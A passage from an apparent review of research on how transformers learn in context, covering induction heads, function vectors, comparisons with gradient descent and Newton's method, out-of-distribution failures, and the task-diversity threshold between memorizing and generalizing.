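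Pseudo-counts can come from a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence. This token is the same in every prompt, so attention to it can add the same amount to the probability of every state. In the table above, transition counting uses three matching positions. If each gets one unit of attention and the start token gets two, divided equally between A and B, the probability of B is $(2+1)/(3+2) = 0.6$, which matches the formula.

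D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks on chains with five states and $k = 2$. In one set of chains, the transition probabilities after each pair of states were independent of those after every other pair, so exact counting with pseudo-counts is optimal. Networks with a start token came close to this optimum at all sequence lengths. Networks without a start token also approached it by using partial matches.

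In another set of chains, pairs with the same most recent state had similar transition probabilities. On these chains, the trained networks clearly outperformed counting with any of the fixed pseudo-counts tested. A hand-built circuit in which only the two values of $\beta$ were trainable matched the fully trained networks. A standard two-layer transformer developed the same attention patterns. The Bayesian predictor has no simple formula for these chains, and the networks were not compared with it, so it is unknown how close they came to the optimum.

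Feder and Urbanke measured the gap between a network's loss and the exact Bayesian predictor's on a related problem. The next state depended only on the present one, but all 64 rows of the transition matrix were variations on one common distribution. The successors of one state are therefore evidence about the successors of another, and counting only the successors of the present state misses this evidence. After 256 and 1,024 tokens, the gap for eight-layer networks was at most 0.0052 bits per token. These networks must have done more than count transitions from the present state.

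### Induction heads in language models

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measure in-context learning by how much lower a network's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, rather than by accuracy on few-shot prompts. They tracked this measure over the training of 34 transformers.

In networks with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Individual predictions also changed as expected. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the networks became better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then.

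To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key mixes the keys of the current and previous tokens, which lets a single layer form an induction head. With this change, one-layer networks acquired the ability they otherwise lack, and deeper networks acquired it earlier in training.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove an attention head from a trained network and measure what the network can no longer do. In small networks with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In those that also had feedforward layers, removing the heads substantially reduced in-context learning, but some of it could come from interactions between the two kinds of layer.

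Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models, so the main evidence for these models is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time, based on only about 15 snapshots of training. Both could have a common cause. For example, the networks may have first learned to combine layers at that point, which would make induction heads possible along with many other circuits.

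Literal copying also cannot solve a prompt such as "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", because the tokens after the earlier arrows are "house" and "cat" and the answer is "dog". Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest that heads in large models also complete patterns approximately, by matching similar tokens. They found that some heads that copy literally also seem to take part in more abstract tasks. But a head that matches "chien" with "chat" would still have to produce "dog" instead of "cat", so something besides the match must supply the translation.

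### Vectors that encode a task

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) independently identified a candidate for the missing part. A task vector is an activation that a network computes while it processes examples, typically at the last arrow. Researchers save the vector and insert it into a forward pass on a prompt without examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the vector as successfully formed if the network then performs nearly as well as it does with examples, and better than it does with neither examples nor the vector. The saved vector comes from a prompt that doesn't include the new input, so it can't simply contain the answer for that input.

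Todd and colleagues traced the information to particular attention heads. For each head $a$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output over prompts with correct examples, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the outputs in each prompt, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the output of one head with its average. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$,

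$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ is the network. A small number of heads had high scores across many tasks. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of these heads. When the researchers added it to the activations for an unrelated prompt, language models such as GPT-J carried out the task. The method is not the only way to find such heads: *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects them without shuffled prompts, from a single forward pass per prompt.

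The heads attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, as induction heads might, but some of them don't show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also form in small models trained from scratch. It conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, the kind of quantity attention computes. In a language model, such a sum need not contain the skill itself and may only have to identify a skill the model learned in training. That would put these tasks near the recognition end of the spectrum that Brown and colleagues described for GPT-3.

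*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how compact this information is. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all showed one factual relation, and then corrupted versions of the same prompts. Copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 activation dimensions from the intact prompt into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying the remaining dimensions restored none of it. Inserting the component for a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation.

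An intervention of this kind can steer a network through directions it doesn't normally use. Tang and colleagues checked for this by intervening on random subspaces of the same size and on subspaces from other tasks, and found little effect. They don't claim to have found the whole circuit.

### Which heads do few-shot prompts depend on?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors. They scored every head in 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, for both properties and took the top 2% on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But a typical head in either group still scored higher than 90 to 95% of all heads on the other group's measure, so removing the top induction heads also removes some of the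 function-vector mechanism, which earlier ablations had not taken into account.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds of head mattered about equally.

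The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In the larger models, this difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as model size increased. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from what they measured. Copying helps to predict a long text because names and phrases recur in it, but it helps much less with a few-shot prompt whose answer hasn't occurred before.

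The comparison favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. They used different tasks to select the heads and to test the models, but this does not remove the advantage. They also found that large models can do without most of their induction heads on few-shot prompts as long as the top function-vector heads remain, and this finding is more robust.

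Induction heads may still be important during training. In the seven Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise afterwards. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, but no head changed in the other direction.

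Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early form of function-vector heads. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads that change might perform both functions, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of harm to few-shot learning, which we wouldn't expect if it depended on heads that perform both functions. Removing induction heads during training would test the first conjecture more directly, but they leave this to future work.

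### An induction head as a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues reply that an induction head can be read as a special case of gradient descent. In their experiment with inputs and outputs as separate tokens, copying seemed to merge the two, and they regard it as the second crucial mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head also starts by copying, which is useful for the same reason. Nichani and colleagues (2024) note in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that each output in a prompt of examples depends only on the task and the token just before it.

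For a Markov chain, the equivalence takes only a few lines. Treat each state as an input and the next state as its output, and represent state $j$ by a vector $u_j$ with a one in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. For a linear model that starts from zero, one gradient step on the squared error over $N$ transitions gives the prediction

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} u_{x_{t+1}}\,(u_{x_t}^\top u_i)$$

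when the present state is $i$. The dot product is one if $x_t$ is $i$ and zero otherwise, so the entry for state $j$ is $\eta\, c_{ij}/N$. The gradient step has counted the transitions.

In A B A B A A there are five transitions, and the prediction is $2\eta/5$ for B and $\eta/5$ for A. A step size of $5/3$ turns these numbers into the observed shares, $2/3$ and $1/3$. In general the step size would have to be $N/N_i$, which depends on how often the chain has left the current state. Softmax attention makes this adjustment because it divides by the number of matches, but a linear layer with a fixed step size can't. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) instead uses mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that can keep probabilities positive and make them sum to one.

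The reply works for counting, but it makes gradient descent a very broad category, since any head that sums earlier tokens weighted by their similarity to the current one would qualify. It also doesn't address function vectors, which large models seem to rely on for few-shot prompts.

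## Does a trained network run the algorithm whose predictions it matches?

Describing a network as running gradient descent, rather than just computing a similarity-weighted sum, is informative only if gradient descent makes predictions that other algorithms don't. On ordinary prompts, its predictions hardly differ from theirs. Garg and colleagues concluded from their network's low error that it "encodes an algorithm", but many algorithms for linear regression give the same or nearly the same answer. For the examples $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, gradient descent run to convergence and Newton's method both give a weight of 2, and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 gives 1.996.

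The methods agree even when the examples don't determine the task. If the only example is $(1, 0) \to 2$, every weight vector of the form $(2, c)$ fits. Gradient descent from zero never changes the second coordinate, so it ends at $(2, 0)$, the shortest of these vectors. Newton's method and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty also give $(2, 0)$.

Constructions show which algorithms a transformer can run, but they also can't identify the one a trained transformer does run, because they exist for several algorithms. Researchers have written down transformer weights for gradient descent and ridge regression, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) adds a linear-attention transformer that computes the least-squares formula directly for simple regression.

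Other tests can separate the algorithms, though each leaves something open.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error after each layer | How fast the predictions improve, which differs between algorithms | Different algorithms can improve equally fast |
| Ill-conditioned inputs, which vary far more in some directions than in others | Whether the network struggles where gradient descent is slow | Which of the faster methods it uses |
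| Prompts unlike those in training | Whether the procedure works on any data, as a textbook algorithm does | Whether the network has no such procedure or one with a limited range |
| Decoding intermediate values with probes | Whether the activations contain a quantity that the algorithm computes on the way | Whether the network uses that quantity |
| Changing the activations | Whether later layers depend on that quantity | How the earlier layers computed it |

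### Newton's method and progress from layer to layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used the first two tests. Their alternative to gradient descent is the iterative Newton's method, which approximates the inverse of $S = X^\top X$. It starts from $M_0 = \alpha S$ with a small positive $\alpha$ and repeats

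$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

The method is fast because

$$I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2$$

The matrix $I - M_k S$ measures how far $M_k$ is from the inverse of $S$, and each iteration of Newton's method squares it. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor. In the example with $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, $S$ is 5 and $X^\top y$ is 10. If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = 0.1$ and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.2, both give a first estimate of 1.

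| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Here, $k$ further updates of Newton's method make as much progress as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent. In general, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Newton's method needs only about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

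Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network as Garg and colleagues had. They then froze the network and trained a new final linear map for each layer to get a prediction from every layer. The predictions improved with depth. For each layer, the researchers looked for the number of steps after which an algorithm's errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors.

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the layer before it. The number of gradient descent steps that best matched each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The pattern ended in the last few layers because the network and both algorithms had nearly reached the least-squares solution.

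This difference in speed is better evidence than the similarity scores, which were close. The network's errors had a similarity of 0.991 to those of Newton's method and 0.957 to those of gradient descent. When Fu and colleagues treated an LSTM in the same way, its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, which suggests that the newly trained linear maps were not the source of the transformer's improvement. The LSTM's errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which takes one step for each example as it arrives.

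For the second test, the researchers used inputs with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, and drew new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge on these prompts. The network performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as for inputs that vary equally in all directions. A 12-layer network that takes one gradient step per layer could not have performed this well.

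Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations, but their construction doesn't describe the trained network. With 12 layers, it would run only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that match the network's predictions. The construction also replaces the softmax and lets every position attend to all others. Fu and colleagues claim that the trained network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, but not that it runs Newton iterations specifically. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, matches the layers in the same regular way.

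### What is left of gradient descent

Defenders of gradient descent can answer that trained networks improve on the plain method by preconditioning and curvature correction, but preconditioning with a fixed matrix is not enough. Ahn and colleagues' matrices can't help when the slow-converging directions differ from prompt to prompt. Even with a well-chosen fixed matrix, gradient descent shrinks its error by only a constant factor at each step, and the middle layers of Fu and colleagues' network reduced error faster than that.

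Curvature correction, as in von Oswald and colleagues' GD++, is a better answer because the layer computes the correction from the examples in the prompt, so it adapts to each prompt's difficult directions. Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method and match its speed by implicitly approximating the inverse. Fu and colleagues cite this result in support of their own view, but it could equally support von Oswald and colleagues' view.

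So the two camps disagree less about deep networks than their papers' titles suggest, because both say each layer uses the curvature of the prompt's data. The experiments rule out the original hypothesis in its simplest form, that a deep network takes one plain gradient step per layer.

### The starting guess

The match with gradient descent was closest for a single layer of linear attention, but it depends on an assumption about the training tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues drew their weight vectors from a distribution with mean zero. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, drew them from a Gaussian with some other mean $w_*$. A learner who knew this mean would start gradient descent there, and after one step would predict

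$$\hat y = w_*^\top x_{\text{query}} + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w_*^\top x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

A layer of linear attention can compute the sum, but it has no direct way to produce the term before it, $w_*^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is the prediction the learner would make without any examples. The token for the new input has a slot for the output, which researchers usually fill with a zero, and the layer adds its sum to the value in that slot. If the slot holds $w_*^\top x_{\text{query}}$ instead, the layer can carry out exactly one gradient step from $w_*$.

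In experiments with 10 dimensions and 10 examples, the layer matched the loss of one gradient step from $w_*$ only when $w_*$ was zero. Otherwise its loss was higher, by an amount proportional to $\|w_*\|^2$. Adding attention heads lowered the loss until there were 11, one more than the number of dimensions. Xie, Yuan and colleagues prove that more heads than this cannot lower it further, and a gap remained with 11. A single head closed the gap once the researchers put a trainable guess, $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$, in the empty place.

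How much the guess matters depends on the length of the prompt. If one compares the best single step from zero with the best single step from $w_*$, the difference in expected squared error works out at

$$\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}\,\|w_*\|^2$$

With 10 dimensions and 10 examples, the fraction is 11/21, or about half. With 1,000 examples it is about 1%, because the examples then supply nearly all the information the starting guess would have.

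An ordinary transformer has feedforward layers, which could provide a guess of this kind, but adding them also changes the update. According to Xie, Yuan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that linear attention followed by a linear feedforward layer, when trained to the optimum, takes something close to a Newton step from a learned starting point. So plain gradient descent is the best a network can do only under narrow conditions, which either adding depth or shifting the mean will break.

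Xie, Yuan and colleagues also had two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, rate how similar two sentences were. Adding a smaller model's ratings to the prompt as starting guesses lowered the language models' error. But the guesses themselves contain information about the correct ratings, so the improvement doesn't show that the language models refine them by gradient descent.

### Prompts outside the training distribution

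A network that ran least squares on any prompt would also handle prompts unlike those in training. Garg and colleagues got mixed results even with milder shifts from the training prompts.

Hill and colleagues tested a more severe shift by training a network in 20 dimensions on inputs confined to a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. The network did well on new prompts from this subspace, but its error was far higher on prompts from the 10 directions at right angles to it, which least squares solves just as easily. When inputs combined familiar and unfamiliar directions, the error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share. The network's error also didn't match that of least squares applied to the familiar part alone, so it wasn't simply ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

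The results were very similar when Hill and colleagues confined the weight vectors to a subspace and left the inputs free. The Bayesian view predicts failure in this case, since weight vectors outside the subspace have a prior probability of zero. It makes no prediction for confined inputs, but it is hard to see how the network could have learned to handle the other directions. The network's first linear map, which turns inputs into activations, never had to represent those directions correctly, so the later layers may have received a distorted version of the examples.

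Hill and colleagues add that their networks do worse than least squares even on ordinary prompts. Once there are more examples than dimensions, the error of least squares is several orders of magnitude lower. This gap shows that the networks are not computing exact least squares, but it doesn't rule out that they run some other algorithm, since the error of the researchers' ridge regression baseline was also orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

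Just before the final readout, the activations for prompts from the training subspace varied mainly along two directions, which were almost the same for every prompt. For prompts from outside the subspace, the main directions changed from one prompt to the next. A statistical test based on the two directions accepted 94% of prompts from the subspace and 19% of those from outside it. For a network trained on the full space, it accepted 91% and 93%. Errors were also lower on prompts that showed the two-direction pattern more clearly.

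Removing everything from these activations except the two main directions came close to an intervention. The predictions barely changed, with a mean squared difference of 0.195 for the network trained on the subspace and 0.09 for the other. But the removal took place after the last layer, when the network only has to read off a single number. The pattern is a good warning sign for unfamiliar prompts, but it provides little evidence about how the network arrived at its answer.

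Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, studied even simpler functions, $f(x) = ax + b$ with single-number inputs. They trained over 30 transformers, with up to 18 layers, for 500,000 steps each. In the main experiment, they drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ from a standard Gaussian during training. They then tested the networks on functions whose coefficients had a larger standard deviation, with the same input distribution. The table gives the mean squared errors, excluding the first two predictions in each prompt because two examples are needed to determine a line.

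| Predictor | Standard deviation 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 1 layer and 1 head | 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| Network with 12 layers and 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Network with 18 layers and 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of the 3 nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.19 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

Least squares has zero error in all of these columns. At a standard deviation of 10, even the largest network's error is many times that of averaging the three nearest neighbours, a method that Garg and colleagues' network easily beat on ordinary prompts.

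Naim and colleagues traced the failures to what they call boundary values. The predictions of a network trained on standard Gaussians follow $f(x) = x$ up to a certain point, then stop rising. They conjecture that the network has memorized the largest and smallest outputs in its training data and uses them as limits. The architecture probably contributes. In the GPT-2 design, a normalization step limits the length of the final vector before the readout, so the prediction has a ceiling that training can raise but not remove, whatever the earlier layers compute.

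A wider range of training functions should then help, and Naim and colleagues report that it does, though it reduces accuracy on small values. Their results differ between network sizes. At a standard deviation of 10, a 6-layer network trained on coefficients between −5 and 5 had 12% of the error of always predicting zero, compared with 44% for one trained on standard Gaussians. The wider range did not help the 12-layer networks there, where the figures were 50% and 37%.

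Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to size. When they made the hidden weights 10 times as large but kept the inputs as in training, the mean squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of $10^8$. For any method whose predictions scale with the outputs, it would rise by a factor of 100, because the error is squared. Gradient descent, which can keep running until it converges, reached about the same precision as before.

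The networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues failed for another reason. Their inputs were of the usual kind, but their prior did not fit the test functions. Even the network trained on both dense and sparse functions had learned only to select between the priors in its training data, not to find a suitable prior for any prompt.

### No algorithm, or one with a limited range?

One can read these failures as evidence that the networks have no general algorithm. Naim and colleagues conclude that their networks do not use linear regression, because a procedure that calculated $a$ and $b$ from the examples would still work when they were large. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a critique of general-purpose models, interprets Hill and colleagues' results as memorization rather than an algorithm, but considers the wider question unsettled.

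On the other reading, the network has a procedure that works for new tasks, but only for the kinds of numbers and directions that occurred in training. Liu, Grogan and colleagues give a reason why the procedure would fail beyond these. Gradient descent and Newton's method both rely on multiplying numbers, which softmax attention does poorly. The researchers prove that a single layer with one head cannot even square its inputs exactly. In their experiments, 2-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with an error of $10^{-8}$, while 8-layer transformers still multiplied with an error of $10^{-6}$. If a network learned to approximate multiplication only over the range used in training, its algorithm would become inaccurate outside that range.

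Linear attention doesn't have this problem, since it consists of multiplications. Liu, Grogan and colleagues trained a 3-layer linear-attention model to reproduce a single gradient step, and applying the model repeatedly gave an error of about $10^{-13}$. But they had to give it the steps as training targets, and did not get a network to learn such a precise algorithm from prompts alone.

Memorization also explains the networks' successes poorly. Garg and colleagues' network was far more accurate than it could have been by reusing the closest of its 32 million training tasks, and Fu and colleagues' network solved ill-conditioned prompts whose difficult directions were new each time. Garg and colleagues' network was trained only on inputs that vary equally in all directions, and it stopped improving on inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The two networks had the same architecture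 and size but different training data, so their different results are what one would expect if training determines the range of inputs on which the procedure works.

An experiment with cosine curves supports the same reading. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 model trained only on multiples of $\cos(\pi x)$ got worse as the test functions moved away from them. A second model, trained on multiples of $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$ or $\cos(3\pi x)$ but never on a sum of them, still predicted sums of the three with negligible error. A regression on the three cosines could do this, but a network that retrieved its training functions could not, and neither could an exact Bayesian predictor, because its prior would rule out every sum.

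*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* reports experiments in which more varied training data had a similar effect. Transformers more complex than a single linear layer coped better with shifted inputs, especially if the input distribution had varied from prompt to prompt during training. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) adds some theoretical support by proving that in-context learning can withstand certain differences between training and test tasks, though not arbitrary ones.

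On balance, the evidence favours a procedure that works within a limited range. That range includes the directions of the inputs and the prior over tasks as well as an interval of numbers, and it can be surprisingly narrow. Within it, deep networks behave like a second-order method, but nobody in this dispute has identified the procedure by its intermediate steps. Fu and colleagues compared predictions, and Hill and colleagues changed the activations only after the last layer. A more direct experiment would alter the network's estimate halfway through and measure how quickly the remaining layers correct it. Gradient descent would shrink the disturbance by a constant factor per step, whereas Newton's method would square it if the disturbance were in its approximate inverse.

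## What makes a network stop memorizing tasks and start learning new ones?

How broadly a trained network's procedure works depends on its training data, and researchers can vary the number of tasks in that data more precisely than any other property. Garg and colleagues' network learned new linear functions after training on only 10,000 weight vectors. This is odd because the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss but does badly on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks to find out when a network stops behaving like the memorizing predictor.

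### The task-diversity threshold

The experiments used linear regression in 8 dimensions, with up to 16 examples per prompt and Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs. The training tasks were drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each prompt had fresh inputs and noise. The main network had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts in total. It therefore trained on two million prompts per task when the list had 64 tasks, and about 3,900 per task when the list had 32,768.

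To compare the trained network $f$ with each of the two Bayesian predictors, they measured the average squared difference between the predictions,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k) - \hat y_k\big)^2\Big]$$

where $S_k$ is the prompt up to the $k$-th input, $\hat y_k$ is the Bayesian prediction, $K$ is 16 and $D$ is 8.

With up to about 64 tasks in the list, the network performed like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With longer lists, it behaved more like ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, and its error on new tasks fell far below the memorizing predictor's.

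This shift could just mean that the network had not finished learning a long list. If so, more training on the same list should move it back towards the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the number of prompts per task. The extra data moved the predictions away from ridge regression for lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks ($2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$), but closer to it for lists of 32,768 tasks ($2^{15}$) or more. They call the point where the effect reverses, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, the task-diversity threshold. They found it in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the number of prompts per step.

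Beyond the threshold, a network has a higher training loss than it would if it memorized, because the memorizing predictor gives the posterior mean for the training tasks, which minimizes that loss. The difference would be negligible with so many training tasks that the memorizing predictor agreed with the one that generalizes to new tasks, but at the threshold the two still differ clearly. By a rough calculation, the closest of 32,768 random vectors is at a squared distance of about 0.9 from a new one, so predicting with it would add an error more than three times the noise variance.

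The network's performance on new tasks does not seem to come from storing the list of training tasks inaccurately. To test this, the researchers replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a narrow Gaussian, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this smoothed predictor. It also did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks when the list had $2^{15}$ entries, but not when it had $2^{10}$.

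The predictor a network learns beyond the threshold depends on the distribution of task weights, so it isn't always ridge regression. When Raventós and colleagues drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks beyond the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution. These networks had inferred the distribution from a finite list of tasks sampled from it.

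### What moves the threshold

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently, but the predictions got worse. They suspect that ordinary training has a similar implicit effect, strong enough to produce the transition without weight decay.

Larger networks have higher thresholds, at least up to a point. A small network with 4 layers and vectors of 64 numbers had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and adding layers or widening the vectors raised it. Widening the main network's vectors beyond 128 numbers did not change its threshold.

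A simple storage limit could explain the difference between the two networks, but not the effect of dimension. In the standard GPT-2 design, the layers of the main network contain about 1.6 million weights and those of the small one about 0.2 million, and the thresholds also differ by a factor of about eight. With a larger network, the threshold rose with dimension, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. A weight vector in 32 dimensions contains four times as many numbers as one in 8, so if the network could store only a certain quantity of numbers, the threshold should have fallen.

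The increase is still modest. To do well on new tasks, the memorizing predictor needs training tasks that cover the task space, and the number of vectors this takes grows exponentially with dimension. With $2^{20}$ training tasks, its predictions moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the network's stayed close in all dimensions tested.

### Generalization that does not last

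Below the threshold, a network can learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. Singh and colleagues reported this effect, called transient generalization, in 2023 for networks that classify items. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reproduced it with Markov chains in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* and worked out what the network was doing before and after it lost the ability.

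One study trained a two-layer transformer on sequences generated by Markov chains from a fixed list. The list held between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states. A network can approach this problem in four ways. It can use either the frequencies of single tokens or the transitions between tokens, and it can use them either to identify a chain from the list (retrieval) or to estimate the probabilities directly from the sequence (inference).

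Suppose the list has two chains with states A and B. The first stays in its present state with probability 0.9, and the second switches with probability 0.9. After the sequence A B A B A, the four methods give these probabilities that the next state is B:

| | From single-token frequencies | From transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Inference | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Both chains spend half their time in each state, so retrieval from frequencies can't distinguish them and averages the two. But the four switches make the second chain 6,561 times as likely as the first. After five tokens, retrieval from transitions therefore puts almost all its weight on the right chain, while inference from transitions has only two departures from A to use as data. If the chain were not on the list, retrieval would put high confidence in a wrong answer.

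Park and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the methods in trained networks. In the first, they shuffled the tokens of a sequence, which destroys the transitions but keeps the frequencies, so it should affect only a network that uses transitions. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the chains on its list than to a fresh random set, which should happen only if the network retrieves from that list.

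After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the list of training chains grew to 64, then dropped abruptly. With longer lists, the network did almost as well on new chains as on training chains. With 128 chains, however, this was temporary. The error on all chains dropped at around step 600, when an induction head formed, and then rose again for new chains only. The network had switched from inference to retrieval, which has a lower loss on the training chains.

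The change was gradual. At each point in training, a weighted average of the four methods' outputs reproduced the network's output almost exactly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights on training chains alone, and the same weights predicted how well the network would do on new chains. They could also reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from neurons in the network's feedforward layers when it was retrieving, but not when it was using inference from transitions.

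Which method the network used depended on its width and on the number of states in each chain. When the researchers made the network's vectors four times as wide, inference from transitions appeared only with 1,024 chains or more, sixteen times as many as before. With two states instead of ten, each chain is so easy to store that inference from transitions almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

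The regression networks went through a similar sequence. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the small network of Raventós and colleagues first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The training step at which it came closest grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, up to 1,024 tasks. With more tasks, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, even when training lasted two million steps. Under the square-root rule, quadrupling the number of tasks should only have doubled the time to the turning point. The researchers take this break from the rule as evidence that networks learn differently above the threshold, rather than just needing more time.

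### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They explain both the threshold and transient generalization by a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the training data and how complicated it is. Their account describes the network's output as a mixture,

$$\text{output} = \rho\cdot\text{memorizing} + (1-\rho)\cdot\text{generalizing}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

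in which the share $\rho$ of the memorizing predictor depends on

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)\log 2$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing files that contained each predictor's code and any data it needs. The memorizing predictor's file has to include the whole list of tasks, so it grows with the list, while the generalizing predictor's file stays the same size.

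Early in training, $t$ is small, the complexity term dominates and the mixture favours the generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with every step and eventually outweighs it. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which both predictors have equal shares:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)\log 2}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

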